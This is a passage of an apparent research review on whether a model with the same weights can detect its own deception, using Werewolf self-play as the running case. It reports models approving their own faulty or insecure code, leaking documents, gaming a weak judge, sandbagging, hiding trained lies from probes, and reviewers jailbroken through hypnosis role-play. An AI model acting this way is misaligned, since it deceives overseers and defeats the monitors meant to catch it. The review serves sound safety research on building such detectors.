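Changing the role prompt made the errors only slightly less correlated. If these correlations held for two lie detectors that each miss 20 of every 100 lies, the second would catch about five of the 20 lies the first missed when both used the same prompt, and five or six when they used different prompts. However, deceiver and detector prompts differ much more than cardiologist and neurologist prompts do, because they set opposite goals.

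Prompts that change how a model reaches its decision may do more to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues asked five models either to pick the better of two answers or to score each answer and compare the scores. On one data set, the two methods' errors had an average correlation of 0.136 within a model, lower than the 0.214 between different models, partly because the two methods sometimes gave a model opposite biases. But on a second data set, the correlation was 0.19 higher within a model than between models. Changing the method can therefore make a model's errors less correlated, but not reliably. Retraining did little to reduce shared errors. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

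*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model's judgement of what it wrote in another role. Six models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged every model's wrong answers in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

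When the models solved the questions again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79 per cent of the time, so seeing it does not fully explain the problem. This would be expected if the models lacked the knowledge to do better, though Jin and colleagues say their own-error result does not identify the mechanism.

The wrong answers in Jin and colleagues' study were honest mistakes, whereas a werewolf's prompt shows that its claim is false. The findings therefore apply best to how plausible a lie is, which both roles judge with the same knowledge, and less well to whether a claim is a lie, which only the deceiver's prompt reveals.

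Other comparisons partly agree. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from being checked by a model from another family. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's. Some errors are hard for every checker, so an adjustment like the one Jin and colleagues made is necessary before attributing missed errors to shared weights.

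To measure how far the two roles' errors correlate, a researcher could collect Werewolf lies from several outside authors. The model would predict under the werewolf prompt which lies would fool a villager, then classify the same statements as true or false under the villager prompt. An unrelated model would also judge them, as a comparison. Running the test before and after self-play, with new lies from the trained deceiver added, would show whether selection during self-play had increased the number of lies that the model both predicts will work and classifies as true.

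### Giving the detector something new to read

Asking a detector the same question repeatedly can average out random errors, but not errors it makes every time. The way answers are sampled can also make errors occur together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions had no detectable tendency to occur together when it answered each question independently. They did tend to occur together when all the questions in a run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A developer who repeats a check should therefore vary both.

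Changing what the detector looks at has better support. Jin and colleagues built MirageCheck, a procedure in which one model does every step. The model solves the question again without seeing the proposed answer, then works out which visible detail would decide between the two answers. In a fresh conversation, it examines the image for that detail with both answers hidden. Finally, it compares what it found with the answers. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer.

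A villager could check Player 2's claim to be the Seer in a similar way. The software could ask a fresh copy of the model to list who voted for whom and when, without mentioning the claim. The model would then compare that list with what a real Seer would have done, rather than judge again whether Player 2 sounds honest. The copy would have the same weights, but a persuasive speech could no longer influence how it read the votes. This would help only against lies that leave a trace in the record, and an unsupported insinuation may leave none.

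## Leniency toward the model's own output

A detector can know enough to catch a problem and still let it pass. For example, a model may reject code that a user pastes into a new conversation but approve the same code when it appears as something the model just wrote. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the weights and the code are the same both times.

### Errors that a model corrects only for the user

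Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated this failure from ignorance by moving one error between two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own turn without a correction. A model's blind spot is

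*B* = 1 − *a*(own turn) / *a*(user's turn)

where *a* is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's turn and 28 per cent of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 65 per cent. Tsui measured an average of 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training.

Tests with planted errors show that the failure exists, but not how often it matters in use. When Tsui moved models' real errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

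Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, so a blind spot may only mean that a model doesn't look for errors unprompted. A detector needs a different test because it is told to look.

### One patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge their own work. The paper defines "self-attribution bias" as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

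In the main experiment, a model writes a patch, a code change meant to fix a reported bug, and then rates how likely the patch is to be correct. Running the program's own tests shows whether the patch works. The table gives the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches.

| Condition | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
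| Previous turn | In the model's earlier turn, before the user asks for a rating | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-5 rated the faulty patch higher in about one pair in 100 when it rated patches in a fresh context, and in 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same turn.

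Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so a developer could not correct for the leniency by requiring a higher score. Doing so would block some working patches and still let some faulty ones through. A higher required score would have worked if every rating had risen by the same amount, because the order of the patches would not have changed.

The researchers also planted code comments, supposedly from the project's maintainers, telling the model to write insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own.

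In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. In the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases in which a model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. Excluding these cases may make the bias look stronger than it would be in use.

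The bias does not appear in every model and task. Ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, and only three were more lenient on average when the conversation presented the essay as their own. Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.4 points.

### Why tests on fixed examples overstate reliability

Developers often test a detector on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that such a set can hide the bias even when the test uses the same conversation format as the deployed system. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

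That comparison changes both the rater and its relation to the author. Better evidence comes from tests in which many models rated one another's patches. The shift in ratings was largest when a model rated its own patches and weak or absent for most other pairs.

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 100 faulty patches by another model and sets the pass mark so that it blocks 95. Once deployed, the detector reviews its own faulty patches and rates them two points higher than equally faulty patches by the other model. If 20 of the 95 blocked patches had scored within two points of the pass mark, the detector would block only 75 of 100 similar patches of its own. The developer's test would not reveal this drop because it included only the other model's patches.

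Fixed examples do not always hide the effect. Khullar and colleagues also saw it in computer-use scenarios where the models had not chosen the actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

### Why position matters more than a stated author

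Khullar and colleagues tested whether models are lenient toward their own output because they believe they wrote it. They showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and varied only the stated author. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its origin. A given model's average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whereas putting a patch in the model's own turn lowered the rating much more.

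Chat software marks each turn as belonging to the user or the model, and many models represent this distinction internally. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in the user's turn, the model's turn or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal activity for text in the model's turn differed from the activity for the other two, even though the model had not necessarily written the text. Seven of these models could also label the message as their own. The researchers then edited six models so that the activity for a message in the model's turn resembled that for a user's message, and the models stopped labelling it as their own.

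Li and colleagues did not measure leniency, but Tsui made a similar edit and measured error correction. Shifting two small models' internal activity towards the pattern for a user's message generally made them correct more of the errors in their own turns. This is causal evidence that a model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects a mistake.

Position cannot be the whole explanation, since Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when the model really had written the patch. Commitment to an earlier choice may also contribute. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then had a chance to change its answer, sometimes after advice from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of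 the time when it could not see its first choice and 13.1 per cent when it could. Seeing the choice also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points.

On an easy question about which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was not simply copying. On the latitude questions, Gemma still changed its visible answer 39 per cent of the time when the other model disagreed, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. An objection from a separate detector might therefore counter some of the bias.

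More recent evidence suggests that stating the author can matter after all. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled "another language model", whichever model had actually chosen the ideas. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, though for some the gap came mainly from marking down work labelled as another model's.

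The two results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale equals about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, only slightly more than the half-point spread in the code study. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and the feasibility score fell. A label probably has a small effect that grows when the task has no checkable answer. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the detector who wrote the work.

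### Why more reasoning did not reliably help

Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the harmfulness of its code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. If a model initially judges its patch sound, extra reasoning may produce more arguments for the patch instead of a new inspection. The bias did weaken in some cases, possibly because long reasoning made the patch less like something the model had just written.

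Tsui's results look more encouraging. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot of other models by 89.3 per cent on average. But Tsui did not tell the models to check their work, so a habit of pausing to reconsider could make a large difference, whereas Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for an assessment. More reasoning may therefore make a model more likely to check its work without making the check stricter.

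### Favouring its own text among alternatives

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model favours its own text over text by others. The texts differ, so the model may favour its own because it is better. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing where it appeared.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models scored their own texts higher than other texts that people considered equally good. When further training made a model better at recognising its own writing, its self-preference also increased. This suggested that models favour a text because they recognise it as theirs.

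Later tests found that much of the apparent favouritism had other causes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced a measure that compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate estimates of their quality, so that high scores are not counted as bias when the answers deserve them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for another cause, the judge's own uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the votes:

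excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 62 per cent and other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent, so self-preference accounted for only about 19 points. The same comparison reduced Llama-3.1-8B's figure from 35.5 per cent to 0.3 points. Across the experiments, uncertainty accounted for about 90 per cent of the measured effect, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Results were again inconsistent when the judges were asked to reason step by step.

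Chae and colleagues likewise found no overall self-preference when the judges did not know who had made a selection. This was after adjusting for quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between the selections. Those two gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81 per cent of their ratings on each criterion. But the judges in the study rated lists of ready-made story ideas, which contain none of a model's own wording, so the result is weak evidence about longer texts in a recognisable style.

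Much of the apparent self-preference may therefore have come from difficulty with hard questions, which is closer to the correlated errors in the previous section than to favouritism. Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for self-attribution bias, because the detector has already rated the identical patch correctly in another conversation.

### What a fresh context changes

A developer can avoid much of the bias by pasting the work into a user message in a new conversation and asking the model to rate it there. In the discussion of the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers reported that models in a fresh context were hardly more lenient toward their own code than toward other models' code. The leniency was clear in the previous-turn format, which resembles the one developers use when they ask a model to confess to misconduct. A follow-up question in the same conversation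 takes less computation, because the software can reuse earlier results, but it is a less reliable check.

A new conversation will not help if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the problem. Jin and colleagues tested models on medical images and found that they favoured their own wrong answers even in new conversations.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found only a limited benefit from a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, tutorials and scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct.

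| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| In a fresh conversation | 28.6% |
| Once in the original conversation | 27.1% |
| Twice in the original conversation | 21.7% |

The fresh review was reliably better than the repeated review, but its lead over a single review in the original conversation could be due to chance. The study was small, and Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records could not be verified. The weak result also fits Khullar and colleagues' findings, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model. Even in a fresh conversation, the model found only 27 per cent of the planted errors.

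In Werewolf, the software can show Player 6 the false claim made by Player 2, the werewolf, as another player's speech, so self-attribution bias need not arise even though the same weights generated the claim. The bias could arise if the software asked Player 2 to review the claim in the conversation where Player 2 made it. It could also affect Player 6 if Player 6 defended Player 2 on the first day and had to reconsider that judgement on the second.

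The models Khullar and colleagues tested wrote faulty code by mistake, followed hidden instructions or leaked documents under pressure, but none had been rewarded in training for getting past a copy of itself. A model trained to do so might learn to include a phrase or pattern that the same weights recognise in any conversation, so a fresh context would not remove the signal. Self-play in Werewolf discourages such a signal because it would make the villagers lose games. The danger is greater when both roles earn reward for the same outcome, such as getting a patch approved.

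## What a detector with the same weights can see

The Llama model that Dietz and colleagues studied had learned that its reward favoured certain invented quirks, such as giving a country's population in brackets when nobody asked for it. A reader who finds the population of France in an answer about cooking may think it odd, but can't tell from the text why it is there. The reason is in the model's weights, where earlier training put it. A detector built on the same weights might therefore catch something that no outside reader could.

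*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model, given the right prompt or training, can use information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone.

Some of this information is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. Some may be in the activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes a particular answer, which can reflect a plan the model never writes down. A detector can read those activations only if it continues from the same conversation. In Werewolf, Player 6 sees only Player 2's speech, so it may have a good idea of how a model with its weights lies, but it cannot read the activations from when Player 2 claimed to be the Seer.

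### How Split Personality Training works

Dietz and colleagues start by collecting examples of faults that are hard to detect from a model's answer alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task and two system prompts, one neutral and one that encourages a fault. If the task is to review a user's essay, for example, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The target model answers under one of the prompts. Claude, which is shown both prompts and told which one was used, then writes a review and a pass-or-fail verdict. A reader who saw only the answer would lack this information, so the adapter cannot learn the task perfectly by imitating such a reader.

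During training, the adapter learns to produce the review and verdict from the conversation, a special marker and an instruction to review the answer. In use, the software switches the adapter on after the answer and adds the same marker and instruction.

The Llama adapters learned from about 2,000 to 3,000 examples, none of which contained the invented biases. The test used equal numbers of clean answers and answers that exploited a bias. In the table, "masked" means the adapter stayed off until the marker.

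| Reviewer | Source of the training answers | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, no adapter | None | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama | None | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Biased model with adapter | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Biased model with adapter | Biased model | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Biased model with masked adapter | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Biased model with masked adapter | Biased model | 96.6% | 78.0% |

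### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The 50-point gap between the best adapter and ordinary Llama has two possible causes. The adapter ran on the biased model's weights and, unlike ordinary Llama, had been trained as a reviewer. An untrained reviewer may be too lenient. Dietz and colleagues could have separated these causes by training the same adapter on ordinary Llama and giving it the biased model's answers to review. They already had suitable training data, since one set of examples came from ordinary Llama.

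Many of the reviews named the exact bias that the model had exploited, and some cited a fictional Oxford study by name. Training as a reviewer cannot explain these details. Dietz and colleagues also switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked about the model's behaviour in other languages. Its output described asking for tips in German and giving excessive compliments in Chinese. The adapter's training examples contained none of this, so the information must have come from the biased model's weights. The experiment does not show how much this information contributed to the 96.6 per cent.

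Small differences in the table mean little because Dietz and colleagues trained each version once, tried two to four review instructions and reported the best. For adapters trained on the biased model's own answers, the choice of instruction changed accuracy by up to nine points.

Without a mask, the adapter is on while the software rereads the conversation, which slightly alters the activations the reviewer has access to. With a mask, the reviewer gets the activations that actually produced the answer. Masking lowered average accuracy from 96 per cent to 85 or 87, when it should have helped if those activations were the reviewer's main source of information. This suggests that the adapter relied more on knowledge stored in the weights, though masking also prevents it from learning to amplify useful signals as it reads the answer.

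Dietz and colleagues tried to measure the role of the model's own reasoning in a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, by swapping the system prompts so that they no longer matched the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points when Gemma had learned from and reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had learned from and reviewed Qwen's. Because Gemma has no record of the reasoning behind Qwen's answers, they attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This assumes that clues in the prompt were equally useful for both sets of answers, which may not be true.

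The adapter was poor at spotting invented statistics unless it had trained on examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the adapter nothing to detect.

An attacker can also target the reviewer. An automated attacker got harmful answers past the review after about four attempts on average, mostly by role-playing hypnosis. Adding a sentence about jailbreaking to the review instruction protected Qwen3-32B for 50 attempts, but similar changes did not protect Gemma-3-27B.

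### Can an outsider learn the same things?

Researchers usually test for privileged access by training two models on the same data about one of them. If that model has information about itself that isn't in the data, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports such a test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. The other model predicted these effects as well as the model itself did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour, and reports that general capability mattered at least as much as whether a model was explaining itself.

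Other results favour privileged access. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models explained their own internal processes better than other models could, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its later behaviour more than an explanation by another model that gave the same answer.

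Part of the disagreement may come from what the outsider had to learn. An outsider can learn from examples how a model behaves, but the model already uses the format of its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture and is not introspection in the psychological sense, but the advantage would help a detector either way. The results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* do concern behaviour, but its outside explainers had seen only the model's inputs and outputs and had not been trained on the model they were explaining.

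An outsider can therefore catch up when a developer has the right examples to give it. A developer who did not already know about the invented biases would have no such examples, and shared weights should help most in cases like this.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to report its own failures. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. One reward scores the answer and another scores only the confession's honesty, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure.

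*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why honesty could get more reward even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests gets more reward on average, so training reinforces it. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can support an admission by pointing to the trick in the code. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, honesty gets more reward on average.

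OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whatever its real length. The judge approved more and more wrong answers, so the answers seemed to improve as they got worse. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

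A motive is harder to prove than a wrong word count. In one test, the model had read that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Confessions in this test appeared to get worse after training. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to avoid the rule.

On tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it can't be compared directly with the adapter's miss rate of 3.4 per cent. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of cases, 4.4 per cent would mean that it did not confess in 22 per cent of the cases where it broke them.

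Almost all the missed failures came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions can reveal faults that the model recognises, but they do little to reveal errors that both roles share.

Barak and colleagues point out that a confession continues the original conversation, so the model can draw on the activations that produced its answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately to their own answers than to another model's, so the results are not evidence of privileged access. Continuing the conversation also makes self-attribution bias more likely, and the honesty reward would have to overcome it.

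The separate rewards also make confessions different from self-play, which rewards the deceiver for lies that its own detector misses. A model trained to confess has no such incentive, though it might acquire one if the developer started to penalise answers based on confessions.

### Asking a model what it has learned

A confession covers a single answer, but a developer who has trained a model on Werewolf may want to know whether the model has learned to mislead people in general.

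Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train an adapter to answer questions of this kind about one particular model. They first compare the model's activations just before it responds to prompts from its training data and to ordinary prompts:

*v* = average activation on training prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

The difference, *v*, should represent what the model learned to do. The adapter is then trained on general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds, and activations that point towards *v* are rewarded. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English. Without it, a model that had learned to switch to French might answer in French instead of reporting that it switches.

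The researchers compared this method, SAR, with Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new ones. They asked eight models 100 questions each, repeating every question five times, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five replies described the right behaviour.

| Average over eight models | SAR | Introspection Adapters |
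|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report | 66% | 39% |
| Replies reporting a behaviour the model did not have | 29% | 59% |

The older method's results varied widely. It had a hit on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switched to French completely. SAR was more consistent, but a developer would still have to discard many false reports.

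Results from different stages of training suggest that SAR reports more than the contents of the training data. SAR had a hit on at most 8 per cent of questions when the French-switching model had barely begun to switch, and on more than 50 per cent once the habit was established.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried Split Personality Training on the French-switching model, using the public training examples from Dietz and colleagues. An automated judge counted hits on 44 of 100 questions, but none of those replies mentioned French. When replies had to mention French to count, SAR still had hits on 85. The comparison was preliminary and favoured SAR, which had learned from the model's own French data. The split-personality adapter had learned from general examples and was reviewing answers given without the secret trigger, so those answers may have contained no misconduct.

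SAR can identify a behaviour but can't reliably identify what triggers it, and it often reports a made-up trigger. For a model trained in both roles, it might report that the model misleads people without establishing whether this happens only under the werewolf prompt. The researchers also tested SAR only on models trained by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning.

Hidden behaviours are even harder to detect in models trained to deny them. *WaXup* (2026) describes an improved way to train introspection adapters and tests it on AuditBench, a collection of such models. For models that learned their behaviour from example conversations, the new method raised the rate at which adapters revealed it by 5.1 or 7.3 percentage points, depending on how the models had learned to deny it. The relative gains imply that even the improved adapters revealed the behaviour only about 23 or 24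 per cent of the time.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

A model playing a werewolf lies because its prompt gives it a reason to. A detector that catches this may miss a model that lies as a shop assistant because of earlier game training, since nothing in that model's prompt gives it a reason to lie.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this difference on Qwen models with about 27 billion parameters. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately doing badly at maths. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief.

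Three of their detectors used the suspect model itself. The Apollo probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations during a statement. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements labeled honest, so 0.5 is chance.

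| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies, partly because the researchers had set the cutoff score using ordinary conversations. The Apollo probe's verdicts were close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still scored the lie higher than the honest statement in three out of four pairs.

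Training was not the only cause of the poor results, because the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly when the researchers used a prompt to make ordinary models hide the same belief about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained models is better evidence that training makes lies harder to detect.

An outside model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read the suspect's written reasoning as well as its answers. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Still, access to a model's activations did not make up for being unable to read its reasoning.

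The study also raises doubts about earlier tests. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They also found that Llama-3.3-70B, the model used to test Split Personality Training, had limited ability to report on itself. The adapter clearly brought out knowledge of the biases, but that doesn't show the biased model was lying when it denied them.

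In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got better results by simply asking a model whether its own statements were true. The average AUROC across five test settings was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when a version trained for honesty judged the statements. Some of these models had also learned their lies in training, but they had not learned to defend them when acting as a lie detector. A model trained in both roles might learn to do so. The researchers also tried training alternative honest personalities, an idea close to Split Personality Training, but this worked less well than simpler methods. The 96.6 per cent result may therefore not carry over to other models and lies.

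### Whether honest reports lead to honest actions

A model could learn to report its deception truthfully and go on deceiving. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether truthful reporting and continued deception occur together. In its game, four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to a player who is alone in the room, and players who enter the fourth lose a point. One player knows which room to avoid. That player is told to maximise points but is not told to deceive the others.

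As the informed player, Qwen3.6-27B deceived the others in 86 per cent of 49 games. The researchers then tried two ways of making it more honest.

The first was activation steering, which changes the model's activations as it writes and leaves its weights alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, developed this version, called Steer-to-Target-Projection. They gave a model 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asked about it. The model answered once under an instruction to be truthful and once under an instruction to deflect. The difference between the two sets of activations gave an honesty direction, *v*. During writing, the software measures how far each token's activation *h* extends along *v*. If this value, *ρ*, is below a threshold, the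 software replaces *h* with

*h* + (*s* − *ρ*)*v*

where *s* is a target value typical of honest answers or higher. Activations above the threshold stay as they are.

The second method, CATCH, does change what the model has learned, by training an adapter towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones. The training disturbs the inputs to make honesty harder. Like the steering method, CATCH uses scenarios in which a model reports on its own conduct.

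| Informed player | Games with deception | Games in which another player entered the bad room | Games in which it had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Both methods greatly reduced deception in a game that neither had used for training, so learning to report honestly can also change how a model acts. The difference between 0 and 6 per cent is only three games. Honesty did not always protect the other players, because they doubted CATCH's short warnings more often than the steered model's longer ones.

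Casey and colleagues count saying nothing about the bad room as deception. Under a narrower definition, some of the 86 per cent would count only as withholding information. The result also comes from one model in one game.

OpenAI's weak-judge experiment had the opposite outcome. The model kept cheating in its answers but confessed more honestly. This may be because OpenAI's training kept rewarding cheating, whereas CATCH did not reward deception at all. A model trained in both roles is closer to OpenAI's case, because it is rewarded for every successful lie it tells as a werewolf.

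It also matters when the honesty training is active. CATCH's adapter was on throughout the game, unlike the split-personality adapter, which cannot make the main model's answers more honest. Leaving CATCH's adapter on in Werewolf would probably weaken the deceiver the detector is supposed to practise against, since Herbster and colleagues found that their honesty steering also suppressed deception by impostors in *Among Us*. Switching it off would bring the deception back, because the model reproduced its original output word for word when Casey and colleagues loaded the adapter but left it off.

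## Detectors trained separately from the deceiver

Li and colleagues trained an agent and a detector with separate weights, in a method they call e-PoG (evaluation-side partially observable game). Their agents deceived far less than agents that had learned to examine their own reasoning. But the two methods differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sharing weights.

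### The agent, the detector and the verifier

In one of the three tasks, a prompt casts the agent as a professional with something to hide, such as an accountant who deliberately miscalculated a client's tax returns to trigger an audit. The client, unaware of this, asks why the audit happened. The prompt does not tell the agent to lie, but the agent has an incentive to, because an evaluator rewards a good-looking result and may overlook how the agent got it.

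The detector reads the full record of the agent's behaviour, along with whatever the evaluator saw. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation. An accusation must quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence against it and explain the connection. The verifier reads the same record and scores the detector's report. Ordinary software first rejects any accusation whose quotations do not appear in the record, and a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B then judges whether the quotations support the explanation.

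The table shows the ideal scores, where *c* is the unit of reward.

| Detector's report | Agent deceived | Agent was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct accusation | +*c* | Not possible |
| No problem found | −*c* | 0 |
| False or unsupported accusation | −*c* | −*c* |

The detector's payoff is this score, *V*. The agent's payoff is

*R* − *λV*

where *R* is the evaluator's reward and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. During training, Li and colleagues count a negative *V* as zero for the agent, which would otherwise earn a bonus whenever the detector accused it falsely.

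### How wrong the verifier can be

Li and colleagues prove that at any equilibrium of the game, where neither the agent nor the detector can do better by changing its own behaviour, the agent is honest and the detector reports correctly. The proof assumes that some honest way of acting achieves the best true result, that the penalty outweighs the agent's gain from deceiving, and that the verifier's error, *ε*, is below *c*/2.

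The limit on *ε* follows from the scores. Without verifier error, a correct report outscores an incorrect one by at least *c*, and the gap is smallest when the agent was honest (0 against −*c*). Verifier error can lower the correct report's score and raise the incorrect one's by up to *ε* each, so the gap is at least *c* − 2*ε*. With *c* = 1 and *ε* = 0.4, "no problem" scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6, so the detector still scores higher by telling the truth. With *ε* = 0.6, the order could reverse and training could reward false accusations.

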